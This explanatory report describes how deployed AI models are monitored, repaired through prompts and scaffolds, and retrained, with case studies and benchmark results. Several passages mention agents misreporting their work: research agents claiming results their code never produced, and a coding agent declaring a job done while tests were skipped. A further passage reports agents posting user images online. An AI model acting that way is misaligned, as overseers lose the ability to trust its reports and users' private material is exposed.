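# Retraining deployed AI models on their own use: how the loop works and how much of it can run without people

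## The cycle from release to retraining

A large language model produces text, code or commands to other software by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To deploy a model, a company copies a saved version of the weights, called a checkpoint, onto servers and lets users or customers' programs send requests to it. The company then monitors the model's performance, collects its failures along with examples of what it should have done, trains a new checkpoint on them, and releases it.

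### What stays fixed and what training changes

A deployed model does not ordinarily learn from its conversations. It takes the current conversation into account, including any correction the user types, but its weights do not change. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of its customer documentation, Anthropic commits to never changing the weights behind a given Claude model ID and releases updates under new IDs. Customers may still notice small differences in a model's behavior because other parts of the system can change, including the safety classifiers that screen requests and the rules for picking each next piece of text.

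Developers have good reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. All users share one set of weights, so training on one person's session would change the answers everyone else gets. Businesses that have built software around a model want its behavior to stay the same. A company's pre-release tests apply only to the weights it tested. Raw conversations are also poor training data because they include the model's mistakes, and training on them indiscriminately can damage abilities the model already had.

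Changing the weights therefore takes a separate training run. Suppose a coding assistant keeps writing a function that crashes when it receives an empty list. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an engineer writes the correct function, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce it when given the same request. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, say eight, and a program runs each one against a set of tests. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, which here is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to make the attempts that passed more likely and the others less likely.

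Few requests come with tests, so for tasks such as writing an essay or giving advice, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and use its predictions as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard order as SFT on good examples, then training the reward model, then RL against it, usually with a penalty for straying too far from a reference version of the model. Companies with models in production usually repeat this sequence, and they keep revising the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models.

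A scaffold consists of the prompts, tools, memory and program code that turn a model into an agent. For the coding assistant, it might be a loop that opens the user's files, passes them to the model, runs the code the model writes, and sends back any error message so the model can try again. Engineers can change a scaffold in an afternoon without changing the model's weights, which is why many fixes start there.

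### The six steps

1. Release. The company puts a checkpoint and its scaffold in front of users. People at the company make the decision and software carries out the rollout.

2. Failure discovery. Users supply the raw signals, through ratings and complaints or through implicit feedback such as asking the same question again. Software collects these with the trajectories, the full records of each task, and engineers work out which ones show a real fault and what caused it. Some faults trip an alarm before anyone complains. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the maker of ChatGPT rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

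3. Workarounds by prompt and scaffold. Engineers rewrite instructions, adjust settings or add a tool, and users do much the same with instructions of their own. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to make its default personality more conversational. Nineteen days later it updated the model itself, again working on tone. OpenAI's notes do not connect the two changes, but the order makes sense, since a prompt is much quicker to change than a set of weights.

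4. Selection of refined data. A refinement is any correction, edit, better prompt or improved output that shows what the model should have done. Someone has to decide which refinements are right and worth training on. Models now do a good part of the first sorting, while engineers write the criteria and subject experts settle the cases that need local knowledge.

5. Training. Engineers choose the data mix, the method and the settings, and software executes the run. Only a party with access to the weights, or to a service that trains them on request, can do this. That second route is narrowing at OpenAI: OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of services due for withdrawal, shows that organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning lost access in May 2026 and that existing customers can create no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. A customer in that position can still do step 3, but to train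 on its own users' corrections it needs another provider or a model with downloadable weights.

6. Testing before re-release. The new checkpoint has to pass a release gate, a set of tests that looks for the intended improvement and for regressions, meaning tasks the old version did well and the new one does worse. Programs and judge models produce most of the scores. People choose the tests and the pass marks, and they approve the release.

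Step 5, the training run, was always the most mechanical of the six, so automating it alone falls well short of automating the whole loop. In a fully automated loop, no person finds the failures, chooses the data, sets the reward, runs the training or approves the release.

### One complete cycle at NVIDIA

In October 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA gave an unusually detailed account of one pass through the cycle in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes NVInfo, an internal assistant that answers employees' questions about benefits, holidays, IT problems and company policy. It serves a workforce of more than 30,000, about 800 of whom used it in a given week, sending some 2,000 queries. A router picks one of seven specialist components for each question, a rephrasing step turns the question into search terms, and later steps retrieve documents, rank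 them and write an answer with citations.

In the three months after release, users rated 1,224 answers, 729 with a thumbs-up and 495 with a thumbs-down. At 2,000 queries a week, that is roughly one answer in twenty, a small and self-selected sample. A thumbs-down also doesn't show which component failed. For example, two employees saw that the assistant had no answer, but the causes were different. One asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the router sent the question to the holiday-calendar component instead of the one for company policies. The other asked about the "RESS planning team", and the rephrasing step expanded the acronym to "Resource Planning" when it stands for Real Estate & Site Services.

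To trace routing errors, the team had a language model judge the router's choices. The judge flagged 140 as wrong, but only 32 were. Shukla and colleagues report that it detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which is hard to reconcile with those counts, since 108 of the 140 flags (77%) were false alarms. Finding rephrasing errors required people, who reviewed 250 of the 495 bad ratings and found ten. In the末 final count, the team attributed 26 of the 495 (5.25%) to routing errors. It put rephrasing errors at about 3.2%, extrapolating from the half that people had reviewed, although ten in 250 would be 4%. The team made no fix for the other 91.5% of the complaints in this round.

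The team then fine-tuned a separate model for each of the two faults. Both times it replaced Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta offers for download, with the 8-billion-weight version from the same family. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. The initial pool of data for the router included only 32 corrections. After removing duplicates, the team had 685 examples and kept 40% for testing. For rephrasing, it selected four of the ten bad cases, wrote better search terms for them, and gave them to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B as a pattern for generating 5,000 synthetic examples from internal documents.

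| Component | Model | Accuracy | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 70B, original | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Router | 8B, no tuning | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Router | 8B, prompt-tuning | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Router | 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Rephrasing | 70B, original | 73.8% | 1.9 s |
| Rephrasing | 8B, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 1.1 s |

The router rows show what steps 3 and 5 each contributed. Changing the prompt raised the small model's accuracy from 14% to 86%, and changing the weights raised it to 96%. The old router was already at 96%, so overall routing accuracy did not improve, although the vacation question now reaches the right component. NVIDIA gained a router a ninth of the size and about three times as fast. Rephrasing improved by 3.7 percentage points, but NVIDIA measured this on synthetic questions written by another model, which only indirectly indicshows whether employees find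 their documents. The time savings total about one second on answers that took around twelve.

Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing new models to a small group first and keeping a rollback ready. They also maintain a regression set of about 300 questions with known answers. They do not report whether the share of thumbs-down ratings fell once the new models were live.

A scheduled job gathered the logs every four hours, but people corrected the routing labels, read the 250 complaints, picked the four examples and chose what to fix. The abstract's description of the result as turning agents into "self-improving systems" is therefore generous. Shukla and colleagues call the manual reading a bottleneck that would not work at scale.

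### Three rhythms

The slowest version of the cycle ends in a new model generation. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, with several numbered releases between them. A new generation changes a lot at once, and customers need time to test their software against it, so OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model also has to decide again which base model to use. Microsoft describes how the team behind Dragon Copilot, an assistant for doctors, fine-tuned a model on clinical data, refined it with customer feedback, and now benchmarks each new base model before deciding whether to switch. Microsoft also reports that users of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, kept over 30% more of the suggested code after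 an update, but the update changed both the model and the interface, so the gain is difficult to attribute to training alone.

A periodic update of the same model takes weeks and has a narrower aim. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, each time under the existing name. The March update came thirteen days after the company announced GPT-5.3 Instant and targeted irritating teasers at the end of answers, such as "You'll never believe…".

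The fastest updates come every few hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has updated its own model from live use as often as every five hours. Cost is one reason this is not the norm. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes the trade-off in training on people's preferences. In the plain periodic method, developers gather a batch of comparisons using the latest model, then retrain from the original starting point on everything collected so far. Shorter intervals give a better model, but each extra round requires another full training run. The paper proposes adjusting the existing reward model and language model as new choices come in. This removes the repeated retraining, though someone still has to test the updated models.

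### History: learning after deployment before 2025

The idea is older than today's assistants, although in the best-known early versions paid workers supplied the judgements. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that estimated from its users' replies whether they were satisfied, with crowdworkers acting as the users. When a user seemed satisfied, the bot stored that user's messages as examples to imitate. Otherwise, it asked "What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The researchers then retrained it on both. Its accuracy at picking the right reply from twenty candidates rose from 30.3% to 39.7% when it had started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with 131,000. Corrections helped slightly more when the researchers retrained the bot halfway through collecting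 them, so that the later ones addressed its current faults. Training the bot on its own replies made it worse, even when those replies had seemed to satisfy the user.

Three years later, customers' requests became training data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT largely on prompts that customers had typed into a web page for trying out earlier versions, leaving out data from customers' live products (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, and the datasets contained about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Bai, Jones and colleagues retrained Anthropic's models roughly weekly on fresh comparisons and sent each new version back to the crowdworkers, who preferred the results (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning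 from Human Feedback*, 2022). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training that Meta's models went through after the initial one. In each round, annotators compared answers from the latest models and could edit the better one, and engineers made the prompts harder as the models improved. In later rounds, the engineers also used system prompts to steer the tone and format of the sampled answers, then fine-tuned the model on the best of them, so a workaround from step 3 became training data for step 5.

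## Recording use and finding failures

To investigate a failure, engineers need a record of the model's inputs and outputs. For a chat, the user's messages, the answers and the system prompt may be enough. The record of an agent's trajectory also has to include each tool call and its result, any documents the scaffold supplied, and the versions of the checkpoint and scaffold. Without these, engineers can't rerun the task under the same conditions. Companies routinely collect much of this data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers its consumer assistant, lists prompts, uploaded files, generated answers, the model's thinking steps, information from connected apps, and crash and performance logs.

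Few of these records directly show whether the model did well. The evidence usually comes from what happened next, such as the user complaining, rewriting the answer or leaving, or a program rejecting the result.

### What each signal can show

A thumbs-down is the most explicit kind of complaint, but also one of the least informative. It doesn't show which sentence was faulty, and a user may press it because they disliked a correct answer. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but the answer may still be false.

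Users often give feedback on a model's reply in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, worked with four kinds of critical reply: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points it out and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, some from a site where people compare models and some from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. More than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. Praise was also a doubtful guide to quality, because many of the prompts that led to it on the comparison site were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

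A critical reply can also reflect a preference the user hadn't mentioned. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to separate such cases from real faults. The model classified 47.9% of the critical replies as applying to everyone asking the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

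Edits are most useful in coding, where the product can check whether a suggestion is still in the file minutes or days later. Microsoft measures GitHub Copilot's success partly by how much of the suggested code users keep. It trained the model behind those suggestions on 400,000 samples from public repositories and on synthetic data, so in its account the kept code was used to evaluate the model, not to train it. The measure errs in both directions, because people keep code whose bug appears a month later and delete correct code when their plans change.

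An abandoned session is harder to interpret, because a user who leaves quickly may have got the answer at once or may have given up, as the software blog tianpan.co notes in *Why Your AI Model Is Always 6 Months Behind*. Checking whether the user comes back with the same question helps to tell the two apart. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers, and tracked their gaze by webcam, as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these data to the text raised a model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. This is still a weak signal for any single answer, and few customers would agree to the webcam.

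Failed tests can show a problem without anyone having to guess the user's mood. If an agent's code breaks a test that passed before, either the code is wrong or the test is out of date, and an engineer can find out which. But a test covers only what its writer thought to check, so code that passes may still do something the user never asked for.

Support tickets are few and arrive slowly, but they often describe the damage, such as a wrong invoice sent out or a folder the agent deleted. They also tend to stay in the support system. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter article on start-ups working in this area, most agent failures today end as tickets, prompt edits or isolated debugging sessions, and the same kind of mistake eventually returns.

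### Why ratings miscount failures

There are few measurements of how often users give feedback. NVIDIA employees rated about one in twenty answers from an assistant their colleagues had built. For products in general, tianpan.co puts explicit feedback at 1–3% of interactions but gives no source.

Users notice some kinds of failure more often than others, which biases their ratings, and more traffic doesn't reduce the bias. If the users who rated were typical and noticed every kind of failure equally, sparse ratings would be a minor problem, because with enough traffic even 1% would give accurate proportions. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers in a week and has two faults. Some of its code crashes, which every affected user notices. Some of its business summaries contain a wrong figure, which one affected user in twenty notices. In both groups, a tenth of those who notice press thumbs-down.

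| | Code that crashes | Wrong figure in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 answers | 500 | 2,000 |
| Users who notice | 500 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down ratings | 50 | 10 |
| Expected in a random check of 1,000 answers | 5 | 20 |

The crashes are a quarter as common as the wrong figures, but look five times as common in the ratings. The company could correct the count if it knew what share of each failure its users report, here 10% of crashes and 0.5% of wrong figures, but the ratings leave out users who noticed nothing. It has to take a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone complained about them, and have someone competent check them. Support tickets and corrections in chat have the same problem, since a user has to notice a mistake before complaining about it.

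### Finding failures automatically

No team can read every trajectory of a popular product, so models do a growing share of the reading. Anthropic described an early system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a model named the groups, which let staff see patterns of use without reading individual chats. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is designed for analysing agents. An engineer describes a behavior in plain words, and a model searches a large set of trajectories for it. Systems from 2026 do more to check that the groups correspond to real faults. The procedure is roughly as follows.

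Engineers first draw a random sample of trajectories, which gives unbiased estimates of how often faults occur but tends to miss rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Engineers therefore add trajectories that look suspicious because of a complaint, a failed test or an unusual number of retries, and count these separately.

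A model then reads each trajectory and records what went wrong and what triggered it. It needs the whole trajectory because many failures leave no trace in the agent's final report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found this in 800 trajectories of agents doing research tasks. An agent may claim a result that its own code doesn't produce, or describe a method that it never ran. The study relied on experts to define the types of failure. They read trajectories and revised their list until further reading turned up no new types, and then a model applied the list to all 800. Three experts independently labelled a sample of 50 to test whether people could apply the list consistently.

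The next step is to group the failures, usually with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Because failure reports all share the vocabulary of failure, their embeddings are close together whatever the cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reduces that common component, then uses a language model to compare the explanation, trigger and correction for pairs of failures and decide whether both have the same mechanism. Software splits the groups until the failures in each match closely enough. A model drafts a description of each group, and the system accepts it only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. Otherwise, the group remains unresolved. For a coding assistant, "mishandles empty input" might pass this test, while "writes buggy code" would fail because it also fits failures in neighbouring groups.

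People can check groups of failures with a simple test. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), annotators see five failures, four from one group and one from another, and try to pick the one that doesn't belong. If they can't, the first group probably has no common mechanism, even if its name sounds convincing.

Engineers rank the groups of failures to decide which ones get attention. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an agent that works through records from a deployed model, each already judged a pass or a fail, with any human verdict overriding the automatic one. For each group of failures, the agent notes the size, the typical inputs and whether training could fix the problem. Training can't fix some groups because the cause is a badly designed prompt, a mismatch between data formats or a truly ambiguous request. Ranking by size alone would put a common spelling slip above a rare but dangerous error about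 a medicine's dose, so engineers have to weight the groups by harm. They can't determine from the logs how much worse one harm is than another, because that is a policy question.

The last step is replay, in which engineers run the original request again with the same checkpoint, prompt and tools to rule out a passing fault, such as a database that was down at the time. A model's answers vary between runs, so one clean run proves little. A failure that occurs in 30% of attempts has a 17% chance of not appearing in five runs. Agents are harder to replay than chats because the files, web pages and accounts they used may have changed since, and someone has to rebuild them in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage. *ProbeAgent* also tests sibling tasks, which are related versions of the original, to help show whether the fault extends beyond a single case. New errors from those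 tests go back into the grouping.

How reliable the labels are depends a good deal on the task. Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a person and a language model labelling the same failures reached 0.72 on cases from published papers and 0.81 on cases from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Two researchers on Liu's team, labelling the same chats by hand, reached 0.60 on the detailed categories, so even people disagree about what a user's reply means. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse on those chats, finding 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% did contain feedback.

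Models can also agree with each other and share the same error. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) had three language models label 150 failed episodes and compared their majority view with labels assigned by a set of rules. The two matched in 77% of the cases that could be compared. The paper calls this an audit against stand-ins for people, and it uses the labels only to compare overall error patterns, not to explain individual episodes. That limit is sensible for most automatic labels, because an error rate of one in four may still leave the most common type of error at the top of a list but would put many wrong examples into a training set.

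### Which records a company may use

A company may be allowed to store a conversation or review it for abuse but not to train on it. The table gives the main rules from the consumer and commercial versions of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Google's rules come from its privacy notice and, for developers who build on its models, its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

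| Company | Individual users | Business customers and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user's setting allows it | No training by default |
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| Google | Trains while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Paid use of the API: no. Unpaid use: yes, in most countries |
| Cursor | Trains if "Privacy Mode" is off | The same setting decides |
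| GitHub | Trains on Copilot use since 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out | No training |

Anthropic adopted its current policy in August 2025, when its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told existing Free, Pro and Max users to decide by 8 October whether their new and resumed chats could train future models. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic extended storage to five years for those who agreed and kept it at 30 days for the others. The company presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for a project that tracks changes in online terms, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for how much data the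 company receives, because many people don't change default settings. The later changes summarized in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which runs to July 2026, leave the user's choice in place.

Pressing a rating button can override these settings. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation behind a rating even if the user has opted out, though OpenAI's version of 13 March 2026 did not mention this. Anthropic makes the same exception for conversations that its business customers rate, and it stores them for up to five years. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can switch the rating buttons off. At Google, a user who has turned "Keep Activity" off and then sends feedback also sends the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files. Google normally keeps such a user's chats for 72 hours, but it keeps reviewed feedback and the attached chats for up to three years. The code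 editor Zed (2026) stores a conversation only if the user rates a response.

These rules add a second bias to the one in the ratings. Business customers use models for much of the work where mistakes are expensive, and the model's developer can train on little of it beyond the conversations that someone chose to rate. A later version of Google's terms keeps the same exclusion for paid use of its API. Customers are often free to study their own logs, as NVIDIA did, but what they learn does not then reach the developer.

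Consent doesn't remove the risk that a model memorises private text. A model can memorise a distinctive string, such as a phone number or a password, especially if it occurs several times in the training data. A stranger who types the words that came before the string may then receive the rest. Companies try to prevent this by cleaning the data. Anthropic says it filters or obfuscates sensitive data, OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information, and GitHub says it removes identifying details "when possible". Even with names removed, a job, a town and an illness together may identify one person. Opting out or deleting a chat later helps only in part. GitHub stops collecting data once a user opts out, and Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but neither step changes the weights of a checkpoint already trained on the text.

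Stored user material can also leak even if no model is trained on it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The Jerusalem Post gave the number as 53 and reported that OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people (*OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*).

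### Failures that nobody reports

Failures that leave the user satisfied are the most likely to go undetected. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well models notice such errors by planting them in answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts lacks the condition that limits it to those accounts, so it deletes every account, but the surrounding explanation still reads smoothly.

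They had models revise each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. They then looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint repaired the error and the other did not. For errors the researchers had planted, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of these cases when the larger of two models had written the revisions, and in 80.9% when the smaller one had. On real conversations the figures were 34% and 54% respectively, but there people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had solved the problem (kappa 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors), so the planted-error results are better evidence.

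A further experiment suggests why. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two revising models, judged the smaller model's work. It picked the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. A model that lacks the knowledge to avoid a mistake is also more likely to overlook that mistake in another model's answer. A company that has a model audit its own answers will therefore undercount the failures the company most needs to learn about.

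Users fill part of this gap because they know things the model doesn't. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues passed on real users' complaints, the share of problems solved, as measured by the automatic check, rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But a user who asks for legal or medical help often can't tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible. Some users benefit from the mistake and have no reason to complain, such as a customer who receives a refund against the shop's rules. To find these cases, a lawyer, a doctor or the shop's staff must read answers that drew no complaint and decide whether they were acceptable.

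At five minutes per answer, one expert would need about two working weeks to read the random sample of 1,000 answers in the example above. A model can shorten the job by sorting the answers first, but the expert still has to read some that the model passed as correct, because the errors it can't recognise will be among them.

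## Fixing failures with prompts, memory and scaffolds

Once engineers know what is failing and why, they usually try to fix it without changing the model's weights. A new line in a system prompt is quick to add, anyone on the team can read it, and deleting it undoes the change. A weight update needs training hardware and a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) add in *Learning on the Job* that many organisations can't afford such updates.

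Text also carries over to other models. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, then used them unchanged on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score on six benchmarks rose by nine points. But the model has to read the extra text on every request, which costs money and takes up room in its context window. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that this discount cut the input bill for long instructions by 83%.

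### One failure, five repairs

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests, sees no failures and reports the job as done. But the test program skipped half of the tests because the agent never started the database they need. The table shows five ways to fix this.

| Repair | What changes | Where it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | The user adds: "Start the test database first, and count skipped tests as failures" | It helps only in this conversation |
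| Instruction file | The team puts the sentence in a file that the scaffold loads whenever someone works on the project | The model may overlook it among other rules |
| Stored memory | After the correction, the agent saves a note about the database for later sessions | A later session has to find the note |
| New tool | An engineer writes a command that starts the database and counts passed, failed and skipped tests | The model may not use it |
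| Changed workflow | The scaffold runs that command after every edit and keeps the job open until all tests pass | A faulty test blocks correct work |

The prompt, the file and the note all depend on the model following advice, whereas the tool and the workflow put the step into program code, which runs the same way every time. Changes to code also seem to have fewer side effects. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft and three universities that automatically diagnoses an agent's failures and repairs its scaffold. The system's text edits and code changes fixed failures at similar rates (58% and 55%), but the text edits caused regressions about twice as often (17% against 8%).

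*EMHO* (2026) reports a similar advantage for agents that move around and act in an environment. The optimiser found much the same rules for getting unstuck whether it could change only the written lessons or the whole scaffold. The gains were much larger with the whole scaffold, because code could detect that the agent was repeating a failed action and make sure the rule was applied.

Automated repair systems tend to change wording. When Park and colleagues let their system edit freely, 91.5% of its repairs were text edits. New tools passed the first test more often than any other kind of repair (83% of the time), but the system rarely tried them until the researchers gave it a list of repair types and told it to start with code.

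### Automating the repair

Agrawal and colleagues' program GEPA automates the first row of the table. It needs a starting prompt, a set of tasks and a way to score the results, and works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run the agent with it on a small batch of tasks, and keep the trajectories, the scores and any explanation from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
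3. Give all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the same batch with the new prompt, and discard it if the score hasn't risen.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate set of validation tasks.
6. Repeat until the budget of runs is gone, then keep the prompt with the best validation average.

If step 1 always picks the best prompt so far, the search tends to stop finding improvements. GEPA instead picks at random among prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that have it on several. In a comparison on four benchmarks, this gained 12.4 points on average, against 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

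One of the benchmarks, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from two documents. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line instructing the model to write a query from the question and a summary of what the first search had found. GEPA turned it into a long set of instructions for finding whatever the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of one parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

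Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a widely used RL method that scores several attempts at a task against each other, raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them for validation. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32.

Rewriting an entire prompt at each step can erase the information it has accumulated. Zhang and colleagues saw this with an earlier memory method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. In a single rewrite, the model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens (short pieces of text) to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

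"Agentic Context Engineering" introduces ACE, a method that keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the record of that attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. ACE raised the average AppWorld score of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%.

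ACE depends on good feedback. Without the correct answers, it still reached 57.2% on AppWorld because the agent could see whether its code ran. Labelling terms in financial documents gives no such signal, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its playbook as it worked, without seeing the answers. The playbook can also grow too long. Zhang and colleagues describe a step that removes duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released code adds entries without pruning them effectively. The researchers who re-ran it had to limit the playbook to 100 entries.

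A prompt optimiser can't learn anything useful from some failures. If an agent can't buy an item because the shop's purchase button is temporarily broken, the optimiser may add a rule telling future agents to look for another way to pay. *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second model to choose the tasks GEPA uses. This model reads each task's history and skips tasks that always succeed, tasks that keep failing for reasons outside the prompt, and tasks where the scorer has judged similar results differently. It reconsiders the skipped tasks on every pass through the data. Where possible, it also gives the model that rewrites the prompt an earlier successful trajectory for the same task to compare with the current one.

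The table gives success rates, in percent, on tasks the optimisers had not seen. The agent was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and Claude Opus 5 did the rewriting.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GEPA | ACE | GEPA-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 66.9 | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| AppWorld, normal | 8.9 | 52.9 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 5.6 | 32.5 | 33.4 | 46.4 |
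| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 52.0 | 82.9 | 61.7 | 82.9 |

Automated repair of whole scaffolds produces similar gains. AutoSaddler raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 53.0% to 62.0% on GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone assistant, and from 37.3% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it raised the rate from 40% to 50%, compared with 47.5% for a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand for that benchmark. The Chinese developer MiniMax has reported a loop of this type that ran for 100 rounds.

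### Repairs that fit only the known failures

All these optimisers can overfit to the tasks they are tuned on. When Park and colleagues removed AutoSaddler's validation tasks and the step that reviews what each repair has broken, the score on GAIA2 fell to 50.6%, below the starting scaffold's score. One repair had routed all the agent's messages to the user through a new tool, and the share of previously working tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%.

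Companies repair the same agent repeatedly, so Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, ran each optimiser twice on hard Terminal-Bench tasks, adding new tasks between rounds. The prompt from GEPA's first round raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On the enlarged set, before the second round, that prompt scored 54.5%, slightly below the unoptimised agent's 56.8%. These percentages are consistent with 22 tasks attempted twice each, which would make the gap a single attempt. The prompt's contents are better evidence of overfitting, because the first round had expanded it from 5 lines to 103 and added lessons named after individual tasks. The second round expanded it to 195 lines.

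That second round brought GEPA to 72.7%. The best result, 77.3%, came from the researchers' own commercial optimiser, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. A company with a regression set like NVIDIA's could apply the same rule to its prompt edits.

Published accounts of such loops on live products give little detail. Replit, whose agent builds apps from a user's description, presented its approach at an Anthropic event in May 2026. The announcement, Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), says a loop of offline tests and live measurements turned "weeks of engineering into compounding overnight gains", but gives no figures. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case summaries, a Replit system called Telescope groups trajectories from live use by similar problems for engineers and agents. Replit also compares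 versions on live users, but totals can mislead because a longer run may mean either that the agent did more useful work or that it got stuck.

### Learning from feedback after each job

Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent with frozen weights can learn from feedback that arrives after a task ends. They used the banking part of τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. It went through the full set of 97 tasks four times.

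The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between conversations. In the second, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

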